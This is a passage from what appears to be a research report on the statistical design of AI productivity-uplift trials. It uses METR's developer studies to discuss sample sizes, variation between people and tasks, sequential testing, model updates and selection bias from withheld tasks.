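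The headline comparison from METR's early-2025 trial mixes all three kinds of average. The measured slowdown of 19% was estimated on the log scale. The developers' forecast of a 24% saving is a ratio of mean times, and their later estimate of a 20% saving is a mean of the developers' own ratios, weighted by how many tasks each completed. The developers' estimates were too far from the measured effect for this to matter, but the choice of average could change the conclusion when a result is close to a threshold.

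### How task-level variation adds to the task count

Varying speedups also make the AI-allowed times noisier. With a variance of 0.38 for AI-forbidden tasks and 0.75 for AI-allowed ones, distinguishing 1.5x from 1x takes

2 × (0.38 + 0.75) × 7.85/0.164 = 108 tasks

instead of 74. The increase is 47% whatever the ratio between the two multiples. It is probably a little too pessimistic, because METR's σ of 0.62 comes from both groups combined and so already includes some variation in speedups.

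Planners need to allow for this extra noise, but they don't need a special analysis to detect it. It makes the AI-allowed times more scattered, which widens the usual confidence interval accordingly.

Measuring how much the speedup varies between tasks is much harder. A person can do a task for the first time only once, so researchers can observe their time with AI or without it, but not both. Greater scatter in times with AI than without it suggests that speedups vary, but equal scatter doesn't show that they are all the same. AI might help a lot on tasks that would be slow without it and very little on fast ones, which would hide the variation.

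### Why extra tasks cannot replace extra people

Variation between people is a bigger problem. If the logarithm of the speedup has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people and a typical person gets a speedup of 1.5x, about two thirds of people get between 1.11x and 2.02x. A trial with few participants may happen to include people whom AI helps unusually much or unusually little, and giving them more tasks only measures their own speedups more precisely.

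If each person does half of their tasks with AI, then

standard error² = 4σ²/number of tasks + (person-level spread)²/number of people

Adding tasks shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With 16 people and a person-level spread of 0.3, the second term is 0.09/16 = 0.0056. The standard error therefore cannot fall below 0.075, or the detectable ratio below e^(2.8 × 0.075) = 1.23x.

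| Tasks in total | Detectable ratio if everyone has the same speedup | 16 people, spread of 0.3 | 64 people, spread of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1.50x | 1.58x | 1.52x |
| 246 | 1.25x | 1.36x | 1.28x |
| 1,000 | 1.12x | 1.27x | 1.16x |
| No limit | 1.00x | 1.23x | 1.11x |

These figures are slightly too low for small groups. Researchers have to estimate the person-level spread from the participants, and with 16 people this raises the lowest possible ratio to about 1.25x.

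The effect on the task count depends on how close the two multiples are. Distinguishing 1.5x from 1x takes about 102 tasks with 16 people, 160 with eight, and more than 500 with five, and is impossible with four. Distinguishing 2x from 1.5x takes at least nine people, and with 16 it takes 314 tasks instead of 146.

An analysis that ignores the person-level term gives intervals that are too narrow. In a trial with 246 tasks and 16 people, it would give a standard error of 0.079 when the true value is 0.109. If the average speedup in the wider population were exactly 1x, more than 15% of trials analyzed this way would show a significant effect, rather than the intended 5%.

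The term is zero if all of a company's researchers take part. If the company has 40 researchers and picks 16 at random, the term shrinks by 40%, the share who take part, and the lowest possible detectable ratio falls from 1.23x to 1.18x.

Using more people, with fewer tasks each, can also make a trial cheaper. In METR's early-2025 trial, training, calls, interviews and listing tasks took each developer less than five hours. At $150 an hour, that costs at most $750, as much as two and a half two-hour tasks. With these costs and a person-level spread of 0.3, the cheapest design has six or seven tasks per person, whereas METR's developers averaged 15. Distinguishing 2x from 1.5x would cost about $84,000 with 33 people doing six tasks each, and about $106,000 with 16 people sharing 314 tasks. These totals leave out the cost of finding 17 more qualified people, which could easily exceed the saving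 if the work needs rare expertise.

### When everyone does the same tasks

In METR's design, participants bring their own tasks. Researchers can instead use a crossed design, in which they write a set of tasks and give the whole set to every participant. Because some people do each task with AI and others do it without, differences in task difficulty cancel out. Researchers can also estimate how much AI helps with each task, which they can't do when only one person attempts it.

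The drawback is that the trial now depends on a small sample of tasks. If each person does every task once, with AI on half of them, and the half varies from person to person, then

standard error² = 4σ²/(people × tasks) + (person-level spread)²/people + (task-level spread)²/tasks

Adding participants doesn't shrink the last term. With a task-level spread of 0.60 and seven tasks (the number in RE-Bench), the detectable ratio stays above about 1.89x even with thousands of participants. With 32 tasks, the limit falls to 1.35x.

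Psychologists have the same problem when they show every participant the same words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give standard error formulas for a range of such designs. They show that when the number of words or faces is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. For example, in a design with eight faces that account for 30% of the variance, the power to detect a medium-sized effect cannot exceed about 20% by their formula. Many researchers seem unaware of this. In one area of research, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to.

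Judd and colleagues also show that giving each participant different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, for the same number of responses per person. When researchers can't find enough items, they can divide participants into groups and give each group its own set. The table applies this to an uplift trial with 30 people who do 15 tasks each, a person-level spread of 0.3, a task-level spread of 0.60 and σ of 0.62.

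| Who does which tasks | Different tasks needed | Detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does the same 15 | 15 | 1.63x |
| Three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 | 45 | 1.40x |
| Every person has their own 15 | 450 | 1.29x |

Sharing tasks might reduce σ, since differences in difficulty cancel out. But even if it reduced σ to zero, the detectable ratio in the first row would fall only to 1.59x, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having just 15 tasks.

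The early trials by Peng and colleagues and by Paradis and colleagues each used a single task, so they do not show how speedups vary across tasks. If the task-level spread is 0.60, even a perfect measurement on one randomly chosen task could easily overstate or understate the typical speedup by a factor of three. The gap between the two results, 2.26x and 1.27x, would be unremarkable for two different tasks.

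### Comparing subgroups

A company may also want to know whether AI speeds up its senior researchers as much as its junior ones. If the two groups are the same size, the estimated difference between their speedups has twice the standard error of the overall speedup, as with different kinds of work. Detecting a difference as large as the overall speedup therefore takes four times as many tasks.

Most differences between subgroups are probably smaller than that. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that the difference is half as large as the overall effect. The difference also has twice the standard error, so detecting it takes 4² = 16 times the sample. If the overall speedup is 1.5x, a difference of this size means 1.36x in one group and 1.66x in the other. Telling these apart takes about 1,180 tasks, compared with 74 for detecting the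 overall speedup. If one group does only a tenth of the tasks, the number needed nearly triples.

A 74-task trial would have only 10% power to detect this difference. The true ratio between the two speedups is 1.22, but the average estimate from trials that found a significant difference in the right direction would be about 2.0.

The likely size of the difference is a matter of judgement, and one commenter on the post called the assumption of one half contentious. If AI did nothing for one group and gave the other a 2.25x speedup, the overall speedup would still be 1.5x, but the same 74 tasks would be enough to detect the difference. Another commenter preferred to leave significance aside and just tell researchers that the interval for a difference will be at least twice as wide as the interval for the overall effect. That is good advice for planners, because they rarely know how much two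 groups will differ.

Comparing speedups between groups of people also requires enough people in each group. With eight senior and eight junior researchers and a person-level spread of 0.3, the smallest detectable ratio between the two groups' speedups cannot fall below 1.52, however many tasks the trial includes.

People often get around these requirements by testing each group separately. Suppose a 74-task trial gives estimates of 1.55x for senior researchers and 1.40x for junior ones. Each has a standard error of about 0.20 on the log scale, so the first is significantly above 1x and the second is not. But the two estimates differ by only about a third of the standard error of their difference, so they are little evidence that AI helps only senior researchers. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing the difference itself, choosing the subgroups before the trial, and admitting when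 the trial is too small to compare them. Choosing in advance matters because ten separate subgroup tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### How much speedups varied in METR's trials

The estimates for individual developers in METR's early-2025 trial are too imprecise to show whether AI helped some and slowed others. AI appeared to slow 75% of them, but with about 15 tasks each, the standard error for one developer is about 0.32. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, chance alone would have made it appear to speed up about 29% of them. The 75% figure is therefore close to what we would expect if AI affected every developer equally. It doesn't show that the effects were equal, because a trial this size could easily miss moderate differences.

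The results for different tasks are more suggestive. The more time developers had forecast AI would save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and it did not slow them down when they had forecast a saving of at least a third. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help most, which would mean speedups really varied between tasks. However, Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between many subgroups.

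Another of their comparisons shows how easily such results can change. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI seemed to speed that person up by roughly 25%. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours before the study began. Adding that person's tasks to the group moved the estimated speedup to about zero.

METR's late-2025 trial had more participants, with 10 returning developers and 47 new ones. The estimated speedups were 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones, a gap of only about one standard error. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helped one group more than the other.

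TFD's reanalysis of that trial in March 2026 looked for variation more directly.

| Estimate | Time saved | Speedup multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% | 1.06x |
| Tasks with a forecast saving of at least an hour | 12% | 1.14x |
| Other tasks | 5% | 1.05x |
| Developer with the highest estimate | 25% | 1.33x |

The post gives no intervals, but with about 800 tasks and σ around 0.7, the difference between tasks would have a standard error of at least 0.10 on the log scale. The observed difference is 0.08, so chance could easily explain it.

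The highest estimate of a developer's speedup is less inflated than it would be if TFD had analysed each developer separately. TFD used a mixed model, which treats individual speedups as a sample from a distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger for developers with fewer tasks, so a few lucky results can't easily put someone at the top.

This estimate gives a rough value for the person-level spread. The highest of 57 values from a normal distribution is usually about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the developers did about 14 tasks each, and we allow for how strongly the model pulls individual estimates toward the average, the person-level spread is about 0.2. That figure depends heavily on one extreme value, and the spread could be larger with better AI tools or among people who vary more in how they use them. A planning value of 0.3 therefore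 seems cautious but not excessive.

TFD also used these estimates to explore what the average might have been if developers had withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the highest estimates in the data, the time saving would rise from 6% to 20%, a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, and says that the calculation cannot truly correct for missing data.

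### From one trial to other settings

A trial at one company may give a precise estimate of the speedup for that company's researchers but a poor one for another company, where the people, projects and AI tools are different. Researchers who combine medical trials of the same treatment use the term "between-study variation" for differences in the true effect from trial to trial, as distinct from the chance error in each one.

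A single trial contains no information about between-study variation. An estimate of 1.5x might come from a setting where AI helps an unusual amount, but the trial's data can't show whether it did, however many tasks the trial includes. Most reports of a single trial leave this variation out, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

To replace that assumption, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, measured how much effects usually vary between studies in medicine. They used 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses, each combining at least five trials of one treatment. The median between-study spread was 0.16 standard deviations of the outcome, roughly half the size of a typical effect. In simulated data that matched these trials, the usual 95% interval contained the true effect in the trial's own setting 95% of the time, but the average effect across settings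 only 82% of the time. When the result was significant, the interval contained that average effect only 63% of the time.

The next table shows what this could mean for a speedup threshold. It assumes a trial that finds a speedup of exactly 2x and is so large that it has no chance error. The spreads are on the log scale.

| Between-study spread | 95% range for the average across settings | 95% range for one other setting |
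|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.81x to 2.21x | 1.74x to 2.30x |
| 0.16 | 1.46x to 2.74x | 1.28x to 3.12x |
| 0.22 | 1.30x to 3.08x | 1.09x to 3.68x |
| 0.31 | 1.09x to 3.67x | 0.85x to 4.72x |

The range for another setting is wider because both settings may differ from the average. If the spread is 0.22 or more, even a perfect trial at one company leaves it unclear whether AI gives another company a 1.5x speedup, but with a spread of only 0.05, the same trial is a good guide to the other company's speedup. The conclusion that we can learn little about other settings from one trial therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed spread.

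METR's early-2025 result shows how much this assumption matters. The trial's own interval is 0.72x to 0.98x. If the prior for the between-study spread is based on medical trials (typical value 0.22), the 95% range for the average speedup across settings becomes 0.43x to 1.6x. If it is based on economic trials (typical value 0.31), the range becomes 0.34x to 2.3x. The probability of an average slowdown is still about 70% to 80%, but a 1.5x average speedup falls within both 95% ranges. The estimate for METR's own setting hardly changes.

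These ranges are rough for several reasons. The economic spread comes from only six meta-analyses covering 33 studies. The medical spread is measured in standard deviations of the outcome rather than in log time. Log times in METR's trial had a standard deviation of about 0.78 before adjusting for forecasts, so 0.22 standard deviations would be only about 0.17 on the log scale. Results may also vary more across trials of AI tools than across trials of a drug, because people can use AI tools in many different ways. If so, the true range would be wider.

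A second assumption, that most effects are small, can matter as much. Van Zwet and colleagues also use the fact that most medical treatments have small effects, which pulls large estimates towards zero. Adding similar information about typical effects lowers the upper end of the range for METR's trial from 1.6x to 1.4x with the medical data and from 2.3x to 1.5x with the economic data. The assumption makes sense for a new drug, since most new drugs do little, but it is harder to justify for AI tools that improve every few months. It would also tend to make a company underestimate a large speedup.

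Trials of AI itself would be a better source for measuring the spread, but they are few and hard to compare. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized, and they differed substantially in design. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of AI coding assistants, found that studies define productivity in too many ways for easy comparison. It also found positive effects more consistently in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

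The three trials by Becker, Peng and Paradis and their colleagues all timed programming tasks, so we can at least compare them. A standard calculation gives a between-study spread of about 0.3 on the log scale, close to the economic figure. Three trials are far too few for a reliable estimate, and part of the spread comes from AI tools changing between 2022 and 2025. But the result makes it hard to argue that the spread is close to zero.

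A claim about AI companies in general therefore needs trials in several settings. With a between-study spread of 0.22, distinguishing an average speedup of 2x from 1.5x takes at least five settings. Five settings would need nearly 1,800 tasks in total, while ten would need only about 27 tasks each, before allowing for variation between people. A company that wants to know only about its own researchers can ignore between-study variation if the people, tasks and tools in the trial are typical of its research.

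## Learning, new models and repeated trials

The true speedup can also change during a trial. Participants may improve at using AI or lose some skill at working without it. One task can affect the next, and AI companies may update the model.

| What changes | Effect on the measured speedup | Design that prevents or detects it |
|---|---|---|
| People get better at using AI | Rises during the trial | A run-in period, or a comparison of early and late tasks |
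| People get worse at working without AI | Rises, even if AI-allowed tasks take as long as before | Tracking AI-forbidden times on comparable tasks |
| One task affects the next | Rises or falls | Random task order |
| The AI model changes | Usually rises, but can fall | A fixed model version |

### Practice with AI tools

Surgical trials have the same problem with practice. Cook (2009) describes a comparison of two operations for stomach cancer in which the newer one led to more complications, contrary to earlier studies. Critics argued that the surgeons were still learning it. Some trials therefore require surgeons to have experience before they take part. One trial of hernia repair required ten keyhole operations and then another five under supervision.

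The equivalent in an uplift trial is a run-in period, during which participants use the AI tool before the first task is randomized. At METR's early-2025 rate of $150 an hour, a 20-hour run-in for 16 people would cost $48,000, more than twice the cost of the 74 two-hour tasks needed to detect a 1.5x speedup. Recruiting people who already use the tool is cheaper, but the result then applies only to experienced users. This is a good choice if nearly everyone at the company uses AI daily.

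METR's early-2025 trial had no run-in period beyond basic training, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues looked for learning in three ways. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience had similar slowdowns. The slowdown showed no clear change over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It also stayed about the same when the researchers excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks. These results are some evidence that the slowdown was not just due to a lack of basic skills that developers could have picked up in a few days. But developers averaged only 8.5 AI-allowed tasks each, so excluding the first eight leaves mainly the later tasks of the developers who completed the most.

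The apparent 25% speedup (1.33x) beyond 50 hours of experience fell to about zero when a second developer corrected their reported experience. It was weak evidence even before the correction, because the 95% interval for one developer with about 15 tasks runs from 0.71x to 2.5x. Experience also isn't randomly assigned. People whom AI helps a lot probably use it more, so they would look faster than others even if practice made no difference.

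A better method is to follow the same people over time by adding two terms to the regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × progress + g × AI × progress + d × log(forecast) + error

Progress through the trial runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The effect of AI on log time is b at the start and b + g at the end, so g is the change in the effect over the trial. If tasks are spread evenly over the trial, the standard error of g is √12 (about 3.5) times that of the overall speedup.

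A trial as precise as METR's therefore has 80% power to detect a change only if the speedup grows at least 2.15-fold between start and end. If it rose from 1.5x to 2.25x, the power would be about 32%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 880 tasks, 12 times as many as detecting a constant 1.5x speedup. So METR's trial could have found no clear change even if developers learned a lot during it.

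Surgeons' learning is just as hard to measure. Cook expects most data on it to come from large studies without random assignment, such as one that followed more than 7,000 prostate cancer patients.

### Losing the ability to work without AI

Becker and colleagues warn that developers may get worse at working without AI as they use it more. Suppose a task takes someone 60 minutes without AI and 40 minutes with it, a speedup of 1.5x. If the same kind of task a year later still takes 40 minutes with AI but 80 minutes without it, the speedup has risen to 2x, even though the person works no faster with AI than before.

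The 2x figure correctly describes how much slower work would be if the company took AI away. But it is too high for a policy meant to detect faster research, which should compare the person's current speed with their earlier speed without AI.

In the regression, c measures how times on AI-forbidden tasks change, and c + g measures the change for AI-allowed tasks. A positive c suggests skill loss. If c is close to zero and g is negative, people are probably getting better at using AI, or the AI itself is improving. However, people who notice they have become slower will forecast longer times, and the regression will then treat their tasks as harder. Researchers can avoid this by writing a pool of similar tasks before the trial and giving each participant some of them at the start and others, chosen at random, at the end.

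### Effects of one task on the next

An AI-allowed task can affect the AI-forbidden task that follows it. If AI shows someone a useful technique, they may reuse it without AI, which makes the measured speedup too small. If AI writes code that the person doesn't fully understand, the next task may take longer, which makes the measured speedup too large.

The order of tasks can also bias the result. Developers in METR's trial chose their own order after the coin flips. Becker and colleagues point out that developers might have done AI-forbidden tasks when they had more energy, although none reported doing so. Suppose AI makes no difference, but everyone does their AI-forbidden tasks first and takes 20% less time on later tasks because they know the code better. The trial would then show a speedup of 1.25x.

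Researchers can prevent this by randomizing the order, or by waiting until a participant is about to start a task before randomly deciding whether AI is allowed. They can check for carry-over by comparing AI-forbidden tasks that followed an AI-allowed task with those that followed another AI-forbidden task. With 246 tasks, this comparison has 80% power only if carry-over changes task times by a factor of at least about 1.37. Preventing carry-over, for example by giving people unrelated tasks, is therefore more practical than measuring it.

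### Changes to the model

AI companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while their team was designing a study, a model began refusing more requests and the earlier version was no longer available to them. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between AI-allowed and AI-forbidden tasks remains fair, but the result is an average across versions. If some participants get the update earlier than others, differences between people get mixed up with differences between models.

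*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial, but the result may then describe a model that nobody uses by the time the trial ends. In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) argue that fixing the version of a health app often means testing an outdated product. They recommend that researchers define in advance what they are testing, allow updates consistent with that definition, and report every change.

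For a speedup threshold, the definition could be "the best AI tools the company gives its researchers". METR's early-2025 trial was close to this, since developers could choose their own tools. In the labelled recordings, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% of AI-allowed tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. They completed most tasks in February and March 2025, which limited how many new models could appear during the trial.

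Researchers can measure how much a new model adds by randomly assigning tasks to the old or the new version. Detecting a 1.2x improvement takes 366 tasks, in addition to any AI-forbidden tasks. Comparing results before and after the release doesn't require access to both versions at once, but it can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of practice.

### How a long trial goes out of date

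Suppose the true speedup climbs steadily on the log scale from 1.5x to 2.25x during a six-month trial. If the tasks are spread evenly over the six months, the pooled estimate will be centred on the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 2.25) = 1.84x. The true speedup is 2.25x when the trial ends, and it passed 2x nearly two months earlier.

Adding more tasks over the same six months makes this worse in one respect. With 1,000 tasks and a σ of 0.62, a typical 95% interval would run from 1.70x to 1.98x. The researchers would confidently rule out a 2x speedup when the true speedup was 2.25x.

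A longer trial gives a more precise but less current estimate of the speedup. The table assumes the same rate of increase, 40 tasks a month, and a true speedup of 2.25x on the final day.

| Length of trial | Tasks | Average estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 2.17x | 1.48x to 3.19x |
| 3 months | 120 | 2.03x | 1.63x to 2.54x |
| 6 months | 240 | 1.84x | 1.57x to 2.15x |
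| 12 months | 480 | 1.50x | 1.34x to 1.68x |

If the speedup climbs by r per month on the log scale and the trial completes m tasks per month, the typical distance from the current value is

√(4σ²/(m × months) + (r × months/2)²)

The first term under the square root is chance error and the second is staleness. In this example, total error is smallest when the trial lasts about two and a half months. Recruiting more people shortens the best length, but halving it takes eight times as many tasks per month.

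Researchers can also fit a straight line to the speedup over time and report its value at the end of the trial instead of the average. If the trend is linear, this keeps the estimate from being out of date, but it doubles the standard error, so the trial needs four times as many tasks for the same precision. If the speedup jumps when a new model comes out, a straight line will misestimate the final value.

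Waiting for the technology to settle doesn't solve the problem. Cook cites Buxton's law, a saying from health research that a rigorous trial always seems too early until it is too late. An AI trial can be both, because the next model may arrive before the trial of the current one finishes.

### Repeating a trial

A company that wants to know when it crosses a threshold needs to run trials repeatedly. METR did this in late 2025, when it brought back ten developers from its first trial. The estimated speedup rose from 0.84x for the original group to 1.22x for those who returned, a ratio of 1.45. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for this ratio is 1.05 to 2.0.

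The comparison is weaker than this interval suggests. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the increase. A useful repeat trial needs the same pay, the same rules for choosing tasks and, as far as possible, the same people. Even then, people will have had more practice with AI, so any rise would not come only from better models.

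METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, mainly so that more participants follow the rules. These would also produce more current results, but short trials have limited power to detect change. With 120 tasks per quarter and a speedup that grows by a factor of 1.22 each quarter, the power to detect a change is about 24% between consecutive quarters and about 97% between the first and fourth.

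Repetition also raises the false alarm rate. If AI makes no difference and a company runs four independent quarterly trials, each with an α of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

If AI has no effect and a lab runs four independent trials a year, each at an α of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive over three years is 46%. Using an α of 1.3% for each trial keeps the chance at about 5% a year, but raises the number of tasks needed to detect a 1.5x speedup from 74 to 104 per trial.

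It may be cheaper to keep α at 5% and repeat the trial immediately after a positive result. The probability of two false alarms is only 0.25%, but two trials with 80% power will both detect a true speedup only 64% of the time. Requiring two positive results suits a severe response such as stopping development, while one might be enough for an outside review.

### Checking the results before the trial ends

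Researchers may also want to check a trial while they are still collecting data. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, says that researchers commonly keep collecting data until the result becomes significant. Each check adds another opportunity for a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the false alarm rates when researchers use the usual 5% test at every check and the treatments have the same effect.

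| Evenly spaced checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five independent trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Checking one trial five times carries a lower risk because each check includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

Group-sequential designs solve this problem by setting the p-value threshold below the usual 5% at each check. Two common versions are Pocock's, which uses the same threshold every time, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which is extremely strict at first and close to 5% at the end. For five checks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a Pocock threshold of 0.0158 throughout and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds that rise from 0.000005 to 0.0417.

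The next table applies both designs to a trial that tests whether the speedup exceeds 1.5x, with 80% power if the true speedup is 2x. A trial with a single analysis at the end needs 146 tasks.

| Check | Tasks so far (Pocock) | Estimate needed to stop | Tasks so far (O'Brien–Fleming) | Estimate needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2.47x | 30 | 4.2x |
| 2 | 72 | 2.13x | 60 | 2.51x |
| 3 | 108 | 2.00x | 90 | 2.12x |
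| 4 | 144 | 1.92x | 120 | 1.94x |
| 5 | 180 | 1.87x | 150 | 1.84x |

The O'Brien–Fleming design raises the maximum number of tasks by about 3%, and Pocock's raises it by 23%. These increases are typical. Spotify's guide to its experimentation platform, *sequential testing*, gives the usual O'Brien–Fleming increase as 1% to 5%. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a cancer trial, the O'Brien–Fleming design required 702 patients and the Pocock design required 838.

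Both designs save many tasks if the speedup is larger than the planners assumed. If the true speedup is 3x, Pocock's version has an 83% chance of stopping after 36 tasks, and the O'Brien–Fleming version has about an 87% chance of stopping by 60. But trials that stop early tend to overestimate the speedup. If the true speedup is 2x, any Pocock trial that stops at the first check will give an estimate of at least 2.47x. Such a result is good enough for a warning at 1.5x, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the speedup has passed a higher threshold.

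The checks don't have to be evenly spaced. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes "alpha-spending" methods, which set each threshold according to the share of planned data collected so far. These methods are useful when participants finish tasks at an uneven pace.

Researchers can also stop a trial for futility when it is unlikely to reach a significant result, commonly when the chance of one has fallen below 10% to 20%. This reduces power but doesn't increase the false alarm rate. Stopping for futility doesn't prove that a company's speedup is below the threshold, because the interval may still include speedups above it.

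### Checking at any time

An always-valid method lets researchers check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose, without planning the checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed this approach for A/B tests, in which companies randomly show users different versions of a website. The method produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals updated as data arrive. There is a 95% chance that every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true value, whereas the guarantee for an ordinary 95% interval applies to only one planned analysis.

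The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. In the version that Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, built for the software company Adobe, each interval extends the following number of standard errors to either side of the estimate:

√((1 + 1/x) × (ln(x + 1) + 2 ln(1/α)))

x grows in proportion to the amount of data, at a rate the researchers choose beforehand. With α at 5%, the multiplier on the standard error is smallest when x is about 8, at 3.0 instead of the usual 1.96. Matching the width of an ordinary interval then takes about 2.4 times as much data. In simulations by Maharaj and colleagues, reaching the same power took two to three times the usual sample.

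For the trial comparing 2x with 1.5x, this would mean roughly 290 to 440 tasks instead of 146. The method can still save work when planners badly underestimate the speedup. If the true speedup is 3x, an always-valid trial would probably need only 50 to 80 tasks, while a trial with one planned analysis would continue to 146. But a group-sequential design is usually better for an uplift trial because researchers can easily schedule a few checks. Adobe's version also relies on large samples for its guarantee, which is reasonable for a website with thousands of visitors but doubtful for a trial with 50 tasks.

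Neither method prevents a trial from going out of date. If the speedup is rising, an accumulating trial underestimates the current speedup because it averages over all tasks since the trial began. A company that monitors its speedup for several years should therefore start a new trial every few months, and it can use a group-sequential design within each one.

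## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Adding tasks to a trial reduces its chance error but not its selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks in a trial differ from those left out. METR's late-2025 trial had more than three times as many tasks as its first one, but METR trusts the later result less, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### METR's late-2025 trial

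In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results of a trial that METR began in August 2025, and explain why they doubt them. The trial included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR used the same method as before but paid the developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

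| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

The interval for returning developers contains both 1x and 1.5x, but the interval for new recruits, taken at face value, excludes 1.5x, which is almost six standard errors above the estimate for that group. If the true speedup were 1.5x, chance alone would almost never produce this result.

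METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its method of randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI "now unreliable" and says that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Some developers declined to join the trial because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some left tasks undone when they were assigned to work without AI, and others ran AI agents in parallel and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR considers the refusals and the withheld tasks the most serious problems.

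### Withheld tasks

One of the new recruits admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a 10x speedup. Randomization can't correct for the absence of these tasks, because the developer decides what to submit before the coin flip. The AI-allowed and AI-forbidden tasks are still comparable, so the trial fairly estimates the speedup on submitted tasks, but that can be far below the speedup on all of the developer's work.

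Suppose half of a group's tasks have a speedup of 1.2x and the other half 4x, giving a geometric mean of 2.19x, as in the earlier two-task example. If people withhold half of the 4x tasks, the trial contains two 1.2x tasks for every 4x task, and the geometric mean falls to (1.2 × 1.2 × 4)^(1/3) = 1.79x. The table shows the effect of enlarging the trial, assuming σ is 0.62 before accounting for the variation in speedups.

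| Tasks in the trial | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 2.19x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34x to 2.39x | 73% |
| 400 | 1.55x to 2.07x | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.64x to 1.96x | 1% |

The small trial is less misleading than the large one because its wide interval usually includes the true speedup. With 1,000 tasks, the researchers would typically conclude wrongly that the speedup is below 2x.

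Pay affects which tasks developers withhold. If a developer is randomly assigned to do the 20-hour task above without AI, it takes 18 extra hours. A developer who values their time at $100 an hour gains $900 on those hours if paid $150 an hour, but at $50 an hour they lose $900 and so have a good reason not to submit the task. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to the selection but that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

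Missing participants bias the result in the same way as missing tasks. Only ten of the original 16 developers took part in the second trial. If the other six would have averaged a 2x speedup, the average for all 16 would have been 1.47x, compared with 1.22x for the ten who took part.

### Bounds on the effect of missing tasks

If a share w of the tasks is missing, the speedup on all tasks is

speedup on submitted tasks^(1 − w) × speedup on missing tasks^w

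In the example with 1.2x and 4x tasks, a quarter of all tasks are missing, and including them recovers the overall speedup of 1.79^0.75 × 4^0.25 = 2.19x. In a real trial, nobody knows the speedup on the missing tasks, but researchers can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The next table shows this speedup for METR's two estimates and a true speedup of 1.5x.

| Share of tasks missing | Speedup they would need, new recruits | Speedup they would need, returning developers |
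|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40x | 9.7x |
| 20% | 6.4x | 3.4x |
| 30% | 3.5x | 2.4x |
| 50% | 2.2x | 1.8x |

The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is a share of developers, and the share of tasks withheld is probably much smaller. For example, if 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, 10% of the tasks would be missing. AI would then have to speed up the missing tasks by an implausible 40x to raise the new recruits' average to 1.5x. METR also thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The new recruits' true speedup was probably above 1.04x, but withheld tasks alone are unlikely to have hidden a 1.5x speedup unless there were many of them. TFD estimated a time saving of only 12% even on submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, although AI might have helped much more with the withheld tasks.

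These figures weight every task equally. If 16% of the new recruits' tasks were like the 20-hour one and the rest had the measured 1.04x speedup, the geometric mean would be 1.5x. But if the other tasks took two hours each without AI, the speedup in total time would be about 2.5x, because the withheld 20-hour tasks would account for most of the hours.

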